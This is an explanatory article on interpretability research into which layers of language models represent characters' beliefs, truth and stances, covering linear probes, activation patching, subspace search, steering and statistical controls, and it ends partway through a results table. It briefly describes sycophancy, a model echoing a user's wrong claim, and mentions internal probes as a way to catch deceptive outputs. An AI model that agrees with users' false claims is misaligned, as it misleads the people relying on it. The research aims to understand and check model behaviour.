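# Which Layers of Language Models Represent Beliefs and Stances

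## What does it mean for a layer to represent a belief or a stance?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Almost all current models are transformers, a design from 2017 that processes text through a stack of layers. A small model has around thirty layers, and a large one has eighty or more. Each layer passes long lists of numbers to the next. Researchers have tried to work out which of those numbers, and at which layers, represent what a character in a story believes, whether a statement is true, or which side a speaker takes on a political question. One practical motive is that if people could read a model's internal record of what is true, they could compare it with what the model writes and catch some kinds of deception.

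### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token then gets a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, that encodes its possible meanings. The model's layers add context to this vector. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

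In each layer, attention heads move information between these vectors, from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model predicts the next token from only the last layer's vector for "in", so attention heads must bring the relevant information about "New" and "Orleans" to that token.

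Neither component replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an update and adds it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in their equations. If x₀ is a token's starting vector, and aₙ and fₙ are the updates from the attention heads and the feed-forward network of layer n, then the vector after layer 2 is

x₂ = x₀ + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂

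and so on up the stack. This running sum is the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel through which components at different layers and positions communicate.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so if a researcher finds a character's belief there after layer 20, an earlier layer, such as layer 9, may have written it and the layers in between left it unchanged. A later layer can also remove the belief by adding roughly the opposite vector. "Layer 20 represents the belief" therefore usually means only that the belief is in the stream by that point. Finding out which layer wrote it requires examining each layer's update separately.

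A unit is a single coordinate of one of these vectors. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for the values inside the feed-forward network and "unit" for coordinates elsewhere, while other researchers call both neurons.

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers often compare layers by relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) reports measurements at layer 56 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen 3 8B, which are relative depths of 0.70 and about 0.67. Researchers would still need to measure whether layers at the same relative depth do the same work in both models.

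### Noor and the milk pitcher

The false-belief task, from developmental psychology, is the usual test of whether someone can follow another person's beliefs. Keller and Eisenmann trace it to work with children in 1983. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone moves the object while the character is away, and the child has to say where the character will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must keep the character's belief separate from the facts.

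Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories of this kind to look for beliefs inside language models. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino, and a coworker who did not hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story has two endings: Noor sees the swap, or she does not. A bare statement about the pitcher follows, and each pairing of story and statement has two labels. The protagonist label records whether the statement is true according to Noor, and the oracle label records whether it is true in the story.

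| Ending | Statement: the pitcher contains... | Protagonist label | Oracle label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | almond milk | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | oat milk | false | false |
| Noor does not see the swap | almond milk | false | true |
| Noor does not see the swap | oat milk | true | false |

When Noor sees the swap, the two labels agree, so those stories alone can't show whether a model represents her belief separately from the facts. Across all four rows, the labels are independent. A classifier that detects only the true contents of the pitcher, only the ending, or only the kind of milk in the statement would therefore score 50% on the protagonist label, which is chance. Predicting that label correctly requires combining the ending with the statement.

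Zhu and colleagues sometimes describe the oracle label as the model's own belief, which seems too strong. The label only records what the narrator reports about a fictional pitcher, and the model learned nothing about that pitcher in training. Keeping track of the facts in a story may well use different mechanisms from treating "Paris is in France" as true.

### Four things called belief or stance

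Noor's belief is an attributed belief, meaning that the model represents it as hers whether or not it is true. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that models should also learn to represent the beliefs of a text's author, because what an author writes next depends on what the author thinks. Andreas built a toy encyclopedia in which some authors believed one set of propositions, some another, and some both. Andreas trained a small network, of an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 of its articles with no information about who wrote them. A simple linear model could recover the type of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Fixing that state to the average for one type made the network produce that type's propositions 89% of the time.

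"Belief" can also mean the model's own assessment of a statement. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) uses the word this way, and tests whether a model's judgments stay the same when a statement is rephrased and are consistent with what they entail. Models of about 100 million parameters, tiny by present standards, scored under 70% on consistency across paraphrases. Andreas objects to attributing beliefs to the model itself, arguing that a model trained on text by people who disagree has no reason to hold one view of a proposition, and that the beliefs belong only to the agents it is modelling at the moment.

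The evidence from role-play counts somewhat against Andreas. A model playing Darwin will assert that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a false theory that people accepted in Darwin's time. Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting a model into such a role changed what it wrote but had little effect on its internal marking of true and false. Even after they trained Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character, falsehoods that the character would have accepted moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. They use "belief" as shorthand for whatever stayed fairly stable inside the model while the character changed, and grant that their measurements may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

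*Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) defines the stance of a text's author as a position toward a specific target, with labels such as favor, against and none. Stance differs from tone. "The policy is harsh but necessary", an example from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), is negative in tone but supports the policy. Researchers often use the word "stance" more loosely, and *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) criticizes most earlier studies for giving either no formal definition or a very broad one. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) uses a proxy for stance, the party of the member of Congress who wrote the tweet. Party predicts many positions, but a tweet that congratulates a local football team has a party label and takes no position.

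The last case is the user's opinion, which can sway the model's answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I believe 18-12 = 5". If the model repeats the wrong claim, the study counts this as sycophantic agreement only if the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt. According to *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), the user's stated opinion is the main trigger of sycophancy, whatever expertise the user claims.

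One prompt can contain all four. For example, a user might paste in the Noor story from a blog whose writer wants cafés to give up cow's milk, add "I'd say it's still oat milk in there", and ask whether almonds grow on trees. The model could represent Noor's belief, the blogger's stance, the user's opinion and its own assessment of whether almonds grow on trees in different layers, so a finding about one is not yet evidence about the others.

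### Decodable, selective, used

"Represents" is also ambiguous. A researcher who says that a layer represents Noor's belief may mean that the belief is decodable there, which means that a simple classifier can predict the protagonist label from the layer's activations. The researcher may instead mean that the layer has selective units, which respond more to beliefs than to closely matched material without beliefs, or that the model uses the information from that layer, so that changing it there changes the answer. These claims need different experiments, and any of them can be true while another is false.

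The two endings of the Noor story differ by only a few words, roughly "sees" against "does not see". A classifier could get the protagonist label right by combining that negation with the milk in the statement, and the layer would then pass the decoding test without representing anything about minds. To check, one could replace Noor's belief with a sticker on the pitcher marked "oat milk", which the coworker either does or does not replace after the swap. What the sticker indicates then follows the same pattern as what Noor believed. Units that respond as strongly to the outdated sticker as to Noor's mistaken belief are tracking outdated information in general. The strength of a selectivity finding therefore depends on the comparison material. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a second meaning of selectivity, as a property of the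 classifier that researchers measure by checking whether the classifier could have learned random labels just as well.

Units may also be selective for belief but unused in a given task. This would be the case if some units responded to Noor's mistake and not to the sticker, but switching them off left the model's answer unchanged.

The Noor stories provide a real example of information that can be decoded from a model without steering its answer. Zhu and colleagues could read the protagonist's belief with over 80% accuracy from some attention heads of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, yet the model answered only 33% of the false-belief questions correctly. GPT-4 got 98% on the same task. When they pushed Mistral's activations along the direction that the classifier had found, the score was still only 30%. They suspect that a stronger signal about the pitcher's true contents overrode the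 signal about Noor's belief. In support of that, a direction that set the two perspectives against each other raised the score to 66%, so these heads do have some influence on the answer.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give a cleaner demonstration in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, where they trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Nesting depth was decodable, with a correlation of 0.67 between decoded and true values, but deleting that information from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points. However, other interventions suggested that the nesting information helps the attention heads find the matching bracket. A finding that a model doesn't use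 some information therefore applies only to the place where researchers intervened.

Judgements of truth in a larger model show a similar gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that reads truth from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They split the activations into thousands of separate features. The features that weighed most in the classifier and those that most affected the model's true-or-false answer overlapped by only about 12%. Deleting features from the overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that mattered only to the classifier flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

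*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects: swapping some middle-layer activations changes the answer, even though classifiers recover little about the count from them. A poor decoding score is therefore weak evidence that a layer doesn't affect the model's output.

### When does an internal state count as a belief?

For a layer that passes all these tests for the truth of statements, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four further criteria for calling its state a belief, each a matter of degree. *Accuracy* requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions the model ought to get right, since true beliefs are supposed to explain its success. *Coherence* requires them to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is paraphrased. For example, "Paris is in France" and its negation should get opposite verdicts.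 *Uniformity* requires a single decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. *Use* requires the model to draw on the state, in a way appropriate to a belief, when it produces text.

In their view, no single criterion is enough. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being something most Westerners believe. In earlier work, the pair tested a classifier that had scored above 80% on common facts, and its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. Coherence has the same weakness, because what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent. Use is the hardest to check, since a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs but would write very different things.

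These criteria fit the model's own assessment of statements. For attributed beliefs, accuracy means matching what the person believes, even if it is false. An accurate representation of Noor's belief, for example, has the pitcher full of oat milk, although it isn't. The other criteria apply with little change, but we shouldn't expect representations to meet them fully. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in how models represent truth, and treats the departures from coherence as something to measure.

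On a rival view, a system has a belief if the belief predicts what the system does, and its internals hardly matter. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that behavior alone would reveal stable beliefs in a language model, partly because a model has no stake in bets or payments, but more recent results make that doubt look too strong. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) turns their criterion of use into a behavioral test that compares a model's stated beliefs with its decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains, including kidney disease screening. They inferred a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time for highly capable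 models, and much less often for weaker ones.

That is decent evidence that "belief" is a useful word for what capable models do, but it doesn't show which layers are involved. A degree of belief inferred from sixteen answers could arise from one direction in the residual stream or from scattered components whose effects happen to be consistent.

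## How do researchers find the layers that represent a belief?

Researchers can record a model's activations while it reads the Noor story, or they can change those activations and see whether the answer changes. Recordings can show that a belief can be decoded at some layer, or that certain units respond selectively to it, but researchers have to change the activations to show that the model uses the belief.

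### Recording activations

The most common tool is the linear probe. A researcher gives the model a story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and records the activation vector at one place in the model, for example the output of one attention head in layer 15 at the last token. After several hundred stories, the researcher has several hundred vectors, each with a protagonist label of 1 (true according to the character) or 0, and fits a logistic regression to them:

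p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the label is 1. If w · x + b is 2, p is 0.88, and if it is −2, p is 0.12. The researcher fits the probe by choosing w and b to minimize the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The researcher then measures accuracy on stories left out of the fitting, and repeats the procedure at every layer to get a depth profile.

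If a linear probe succeeds at a layer, the model has already combined the two facts that decide the protagonist label: whether Noor sees the swap and which milk the statement names. If the layer held only those two facts, with one coordinate for each, the four cases would sit at the corners of a square. The two "true" cases would be diagonally opposite, and no straight line could separate them from the two "false" ones. A more flexible classifier, such as a small neural network, could combine the facts itself, so its success wouldn't show that the model had done so. Even a linear probe's success shows only that the belief can be decoded from the layer.

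Zhu and colleagues also fitted a probe with four outcomes, one for each combination of protagonist and oracle labels. The weight vector for the outcome "true according to the character, false in the story" gave the direction that improved Mistral's answers to false-belief questions.

A test on single units looks for selectivity instead. The researcher records every unit during belief stories and during closely matched stories without beliefs, such as the version with the outdated sticker on the pitcher, and computes a t-statistic for each unit:

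t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m, s and n are the mean activation, standard deviation and number of stories in each set. A unit that averages 1.2 in 100 belief stories and 0.9 in 100 sticker stories, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in both, has a t of about 2.7. For one unit, chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. But a model with 32 layers and 4,096 units in each has 131,072 of them, so over a thousand would pass a 1% threshold by luck. Dividing a 5% threshold by the number of units, which is the strictest common correction, leaves a threshold of about 0.0000004. Functional localisers, which come from brain imaging, use the same kind of contrast to pick out units.

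The logit lens needs no labels or fitting. A model normally multiplies its last layer's vector by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. With the logit lens, a researcher applies that matrix to a middle layer's vector instead. If the prompt ends with "Noor thinks the pitcher contains", the researcher can check whether "oat" or "almond" ranks higher at each layer. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) used the method to track the rank of emotion words through models that process text, sound and images. If "oat" ranks high at layer 20, the answer can be decoded there in nearly the form the model will use to write it. A low rank is only weak evidence that the belief is absent, because middle layers may encode it in directions that the output matrix doesn't pick up. A variant called the tuned lens partly corrects for this with an adjustment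 fitted at each layer.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether the model uses what a layer contains. It works best on prompts with the same number of tokens, so a researcher might rewrite the endings as "Noor misses the swap" and "Noor notices the swap", each followed by "Noor thinks the pitcher contains". Suppose that the model gives "oat" a probability of 0.80 after "misses" and 0.10 after "notices". The researcher saves the activation at layer 15 from the "misses" run, starts the "notices" run, overwrites its activation at layer 15 with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the probability of "oat" rises to 0.45, the normalized effect is

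(p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted) = (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.5

so the patch has restored half of the difference. Zero means no effect, and 1 means that the patch fully restored the original probability.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) applied this formula to facts that a model had learned in training. It used causal tracing, a version of patching that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. In one example, noise on "The Space Needle" cut the probability the model assigned to "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A patch that raised the probability back to 0.50 would have a normalized effect of 0.54.

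Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior, and copying it from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether it is necessary. If two heads both carry Noor's belief, each might be sufficient without being necessary, because corrupting one leaves the other intact.

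The choice of measure can also change which layers and tokens appear important. Many researchers prefer the logit difference, here the score for "oat" minus the score for "almond", because probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and hides them elsewhere. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared the two measures on facts in GPT-2 XL and found that the subject's last token appeared more important when measured by probability. Hase and colleagues also restored five neighboring layers at a time, so their effect "at layer 15" covers layers 13 to 17.

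Patching the whole residual stream at the last token of the last layer always has an effect of 1, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. Patching it at the word "misses" before the first layer also has an effect of 1, because that word is the only difference between the prompts. The informative results therefore come from the layers in between, where the effect shifts from "misses" to the last token.

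### Searching for a subspace

Patching a whole vector copies everything in it, including information unrelated to Noor. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), patches only a few directions in the vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

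The researcher starts with a hypothesis, for example that the model computes what the character believes is in the pitcher and answers from that. The next step is to pair a base story, in which Noor notices the swap, with a source story, in which the character wrongly believes in oat milk. The model reads both. At the chosen layer, the researcher rotates both activation vectors with a matrix R, replaces the first k coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector, and rotates the result back:

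h_new = R⁻¹ [(I − P) R h_base + P R h_source]

where P keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and I leaves the vector as it is. If those k directions carry the belief, the answer should change from "almond" to "oat". Gradient descent adjusts R over many pairs to make this happen as often as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The score, interchange accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the answer is what the hypothesis predicts.

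Geiger and colleagues show why the rotation helps, using a network of two units that should output "true" only when both inputs are 1. The network adds its units, subtracts 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is positive. For inputs 0 and 1, the units are −0.34 and 0.94, so the result is −1.2. Copying the first unit from a run with inputs 1 and 1 should have the same effect as changing the first input to 1, but the result only rises to −0.26, which is still "false". Each unit mixes both inputs, so a test on single units misses how the network represents each input. After a rotation of 20 degrees, each coordinate matches one input, and copying the first coordinate instead gives 0.08, which is "true".

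A larger network was given two pairs of objects and judged whether the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The search reached 100% interchange accuracy at the first of its three layers, compared with 73% for the best match to groups of individual units without a rotation. However, Geiger and colleagues measured these accuracies on the same examples they used to fit the rotation. They also tried the search on a network with random weights that performed the task at chance. The search failed when this network was small, but scores rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a large random network has many accidental structures that the search can find.

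The problem gets much worse without the restriction to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted transformation can match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, flexible transformations reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models that had random weights and couldn't do the task. When they repeated the equality experiment with such transformations, the first layer's advantage disappeared, so the depth profile had depended on how flexible a transformation the researchers allowed.

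Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, took several precautions against this when they studied attributed beliefs. In their simplest test, the model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue", and replacing a small subspace of its activations with the values from a story about a red cup changes its answer to "red". They kept the transformation linear, tested it on new examples, and compared it with random subspaces of the same size. They also deleted a subspace they had found, without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, this cut correct answers about the character's belief from 96% to zero, while deleting a random subspace had almost no effect. The deletion test is their study's strongest evidence that the model uses the subspace, because it doesn't depend on activations from another story.

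### Choices that move the peak

Two teams can find different peak layers in the same model because they measure at different tokens. Steele and colleagues gave models one sentence about what Anna believes and another about what is true, each with its own color. Intervening on a subspace at the color word changed answers about Anna's belief and answers about reality almost equally. At the end of the question, they found separate subspaces for the two kinds of answer. Researchers who intervened only at the color word would have concluded that the model didn't separate belief from reality. But a linear probe at the same word identified which sentence the color came from, with perfect accuracy from layer 1 to layer 28 of one model. The subspace that controlled the answer didn't depend on this information.

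Averaging over tokens also affects which layer works best. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 mostly small models on tasks such as topic classification and sentence similarity. With the vectors of all tokens averaged, the best layer was in the first third of the model in 61% of runs. With a special summary token instead, the best layer came late in 67% of runs. The tasks didn't involve beliefs, and many of the models read text in both directions, unlike current chatbots, so the percentages may not carry over, though there is no obvious reason why averaging wouldn't affect belief probes too.

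Probes on the residual stream also produce a different profile from probes on single attention heads. The stream is a running sum, so its profile typically forms a plateau after a layer has written Noor's belief there. A head's output contains only what that head has just moved, so the profile has isolated spikes. Head outputs are also shorter, at 128 numbers in many 7-billion-parameter models against 4,096 for the stream, so a probe has fewer chances to fit noise.

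Whether researchers detect a belief can depend on the type of probe they use. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would eventually choose, using its activations partway through its written reasoning. "Belief" here means that eventual choice, whether or not it is correct. An ordinary linear probe on one token's vector got 31.85% right at its best layer, when chance was about 28%. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and classifies the weighted average of their vectors, got 87.98% right at the same layer. Their explanation is that the model doesn't keep its likely answer in every token's vector, so a probe has to find the tokens that hold it.

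That explanation is plausible, but the measured gap between the two probes is probably too large, because the researchers tuned the training settings for the attention probe and then reused them for the linear one. The attention probe's score ranged from 25% to 88% across the settings they tried. For a 14-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1, probes failed at the vast majority of layers, and the researchers suspected unstable probe training rather than missing information in those layers. A drop in probe scores at certain layers can therefore result from how the probe was trained.

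### Controls

Before trusting a probe, researchers check whether it could score well even if the layer didn't represent a belief. They can fit the same probe to random labels, as Boppana and colleagues did with their attention probe, which scored 28.24% at its best layer. This gives a baseline for chance, but it is a weak test of whether the probe is learning the labels itself rather than reading them from the layer. If every question gets its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new questions. A harder version assigns random labels to things that recur, such as characters' names, and keeps those labels the same in the test. A probe that does well on this version is flexible enough to memorize labels, so its score on beliefs is weaker evidence that the layer represents them.

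Researchers can also check a probe by shuffling the words of each story. A shuffled Noor story still contains "not", "oat" and "almond", but no longer describes who saw what. If the probe's accuracy stays high, it was relying on which words appear.

Testing on held-out topics guards against a probe that has learned to recognize cafés rather than beliefs. All four versions of the Noor story should go together into either the fitting set or the test set, since otherwise the two sets will contain nearly the same text. Ideally, the test stories also have different settings and templates. Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their directions worked on other tasks. A direction found using questions about what a character believes raised Mistral's accuracy from 30% to 40% on questions about what a mistaken character will do. When the model had to infer a mistaken belief from an action, accuracy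 rose from 22% to 38%. But when the belief to be inferred was true, accuracy fell from 91% to 73%, so part of the effect may be a general push toward saying that characters are mistaken.

Researchers use matched wording to remove cues that happen to correlate with the belief. Steele and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another character believes. It was right 94% of the time when the story mentioned only one color, which the model could copy, and 28% when the story mentioned two. They also varied the order of the sentences so that repeating the last color wouldn't work, and checked that a subspace fitted to "believes" still worked with "reckons" and "is convinced".

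### Picking the best of many heads

None of these checks helps if a researcher tests a thousand places and reports the best one. Suppose that a model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads, and that none of them carries any information about Noor's belief. The researcher tests a probe on each head with 200 statements, half true and half false. Each probe is guessing, so its expected score is 50%, with a standard deviation of

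√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. A score of 61% is about three standard deviations above chance, which a single guessing probe reaches roughly once in a thousand tries. With 1,024 probes, we should expect about one such score. The best head will typically score about 61%, and by the usual test for a single head this would look highly significant. If the heads' scores are correlated, the best one will be somewhat lower, because there are effectively fewer independent tries.

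Searching 32 layers instead of 1,024 heads lowers the best score expected by chance to about 57%. With 2,000 statements and all 1,024 heads, it is under 54%. A cleaner solution is to choose the head on one set of stories and report its accuracy on another. Researchers can also estimate the chance score by shuffling the labels and repeating the entire search, including the choice of the best head. The random-label figure from Boppana and colleagues includes this selection step because it is also the score of the best layer.

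Zhu and colleagues found some heads with over 80% accuracy, but they measured it on the same validation set they used to choose those heads, so the figure is probably a little high. Luck can't explain most of the result, however, because the best of 1,024 heads performing at chance would not reach 80% unless the validation set had only about 30 statements.

The same noise makes it hard to tell which layer has the highest accuracy. If the true accuracies at layers 16 and 17 are 80% and 79%, and each is measured on 200 statements, each score has a standard deviation of almost 3 percentage points, so layer 17 will often score higher. Reporting a range of layers is therefore usually safer than naming a single one.

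### Why the most decodable layer may be the wrong place to intervene

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing, a method for locating where a model stores a fact, barely predicted how well an edit to that fact would work. They used it to measure how much each layer of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, contributed to each of 652 facts the model had learned in training. They then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing the feed-forward weights of one layer, to make the model assert something false. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

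Part of this could be a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. The researchers think tracing shows where the model carries a fact, while many other layers could override it.

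Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful intervention shows that researchers have found the right place. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each. With those vectors, editing the selected heads worked much better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edits directly for truthful answers, editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Five of these edits were each as effective as retraining across the whole model, and none of the five heads had a high probe score.

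Successful steering does not prove that a belief is represented where the edit was made, because an optimized edit can write new information into the residual stream from almost any head. This is less of a problem for activation patching, because a patch can only copy in what the model computed at the same place for another story.

The layer where a representation is easiest to decode can be a poor place to intervene, partly because later layers have to act on the change. Steering usually means adding a multiple of a direction v to an activation, x + αv. In a 28-layer model, Wang, Dang and colleagues could decode emotions best at the last layer, where almost no computation remains. Adding a direction for joy there raised the measured joy of the model's writing by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than a random direction did. Adding it at four earlier layers raised joy by 0.55, which they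 report as a 26-fold gap, but this compares four layers with one. Adding it at a single middle layer raised joy by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, with an uncertainty range that just included zero.

Other layers can also undo a change. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied models that make sign errors in mathematics and found that several layers wrote the sign along a shared direction. When researchers edited only some of these layers, the others compensated. One model also had layers that pushed in the opposite direction. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at one layer changed the activations there, but the change faded within a few layers and the model's behavior stayed the same. Steering a range of layers had an effect that lasted to the output.

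Localization can still help researchers choose where to intervene. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering at each layer of two speech models. The correlation was zero for speakers' gender in one model and 0.64 for speakers' age in the other, where the best layers for probing and steering age were next to each other. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used causal tests to select eight layers of a Qwen model and trained only those layers to correct an AI agent's failures. This worked almost as well as training every layer, with about a fifth as many trainable parameters and less damage to the model's existing abilities, although results varied across the five model families the paper covered.

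Testing a weak version of an intervention may be the most practical way to predict whether the full version will work. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast which interventions on a model's stored facts would succeed. The model's response to the weak version was by far the best predictor, while measurements of where a fact seemed to be stored added little.

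## At what depth can a character's belief be read from a model?

Linear probes mostly fail to read a character's belief from a model's early layers and start to succeed in the middle layers, in some models about a third of the way up. Researchers disagree about whether the belief stays readable up to the last layer. Their studies also used different labels and probed different components, and some results may depend more on the stories than on the models. The early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used models much weaker than today's.

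### Single units in Falcon and LLaMA

Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023), in *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models*, looked for single units that respond differently when a character is mistaken. They adapted 76 stories from an earlier experiment on neurons in the human brain and gave them to versions of four open models, including Falcon and LLaMA. The stories came in pairs. In one pair, Ned helps photograph an apple on a tree, and the wind then blows the apple to the ground. Ned sees this in one story and misses it in the other. Both end with the question "Where does Ned believe the apple is?" The researchers averaged each unit's activation over the words of the question, then compared these averages between the true-belief and false-belief stories.

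This label records whether the belief is true, not what the belief is. For Noor, it would only record whether she saw the swap. A unit that responds to the phrase "is unaware that" could therefore pass the test without representing where Ned thinks the apple is.

In Falcon-40b, the share of responsive units peaked at 6.3% in layer 25, and no units were responsive up to layer 8. In LLaMA-30b, the share peaked at 5.6% in layer 19, and very few units were responsive up to layer 9. Both models have 60 layers, so the peaks are at relative depths of 0.42 and 0.32.

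These numbers look close to what chance would produce. Jamali and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values. They set the significance threshold at 0.05 and mention no correction for testing thousands of units. At that threshold, 5% of units would normally pass by chance, or about 410 of the 8,192 in each layer of Falcon-40b. The two peaks are barely above 5%, and across models with at least 12 billion parameters, the best layer averaged only 3.9%.

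The share of units expected to pass by chance is probably well under 5%, since none passed in the early layers. The likely reason is that the test assumes the stories are unrelated, but these came in pairs with the same question and similar wording. At the input to Falcon-40b, the question's vectors are identical in both stories of a pair, so no unit's value can differ between them. In later layers, a unit's two values will still tend to be similar, which makes false positives rarer. If they correlate at 0.5, for example, an unresponsive unit passes only about 0.6% of the time. The share expected by chance probably also rises with depth, as the paired activations become less similar, so chance could account for some of the increase from the early layers to the middle ones.

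Shuffling the words of each story, but not the question, gives a better idea of what chance would produce. This significantly reduced the share of responsive units in the larger models but not in the smaller ones, so luck and individual words are unlikely to explain the whole result in the larger models.

Jamali and colleagues also trained a probe on all the units of a layer to predict whether the character's belief was true. Its accuracy averaged 75% in models with at least 12 billion parameters and 67% in those with 7 billion or fewer. Falcon-40b had the highest score, 81%. With shuffled stories, the average across all models fell to 55%. Each model's score is an average over all its layers, so these figures don't show at which depth the belief can be read. They suggest that the information can be spread thinly over many units, since the probes were right two-thirds of the time in the smaller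 models, where no more than 0.6% of units responded in any layer.

### Layer 10 of Mistral-7B

Zhu and colleagues probed for the protagonist label, which depends on what Noor believes rather than on whether she is mistaken. Many heads of Mistral-7B outside the initial layers predicted the oracle label accurately. On the protagonist label, most heads scored no better than chance, and only a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80%.

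The researchers then repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data. The ten best heads averaged between 76.5% and 78.3%, slightly below the original figure. All ten were in layer 10 of 32. Heads that scored well by chance would have been scattered across the model, so this clustering is better evidence than any single head's score. The best heads for the oracle label were slightly later, in layers 13 to 15, and scored about 97%.

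The result also held for ToMi, a set of stories with a different template, in which characters move objects between containers. Heads that did well on one set tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.86. Zhu and colleagues also found that the words with the most influence on the directions they had found included those that describe the change and those that reveal whether the character noticed it.

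The belief direction in the table below is the one that improved Mistral's false-belief answers. The researchers applied it to 16 heads. They also steered a second small model, DeepSeek-7B, along its equivalent direction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each version of the stories and the percentage of stories for which the model got both versions right.

| Model | Steering | True belief | False belief | Both right |
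|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
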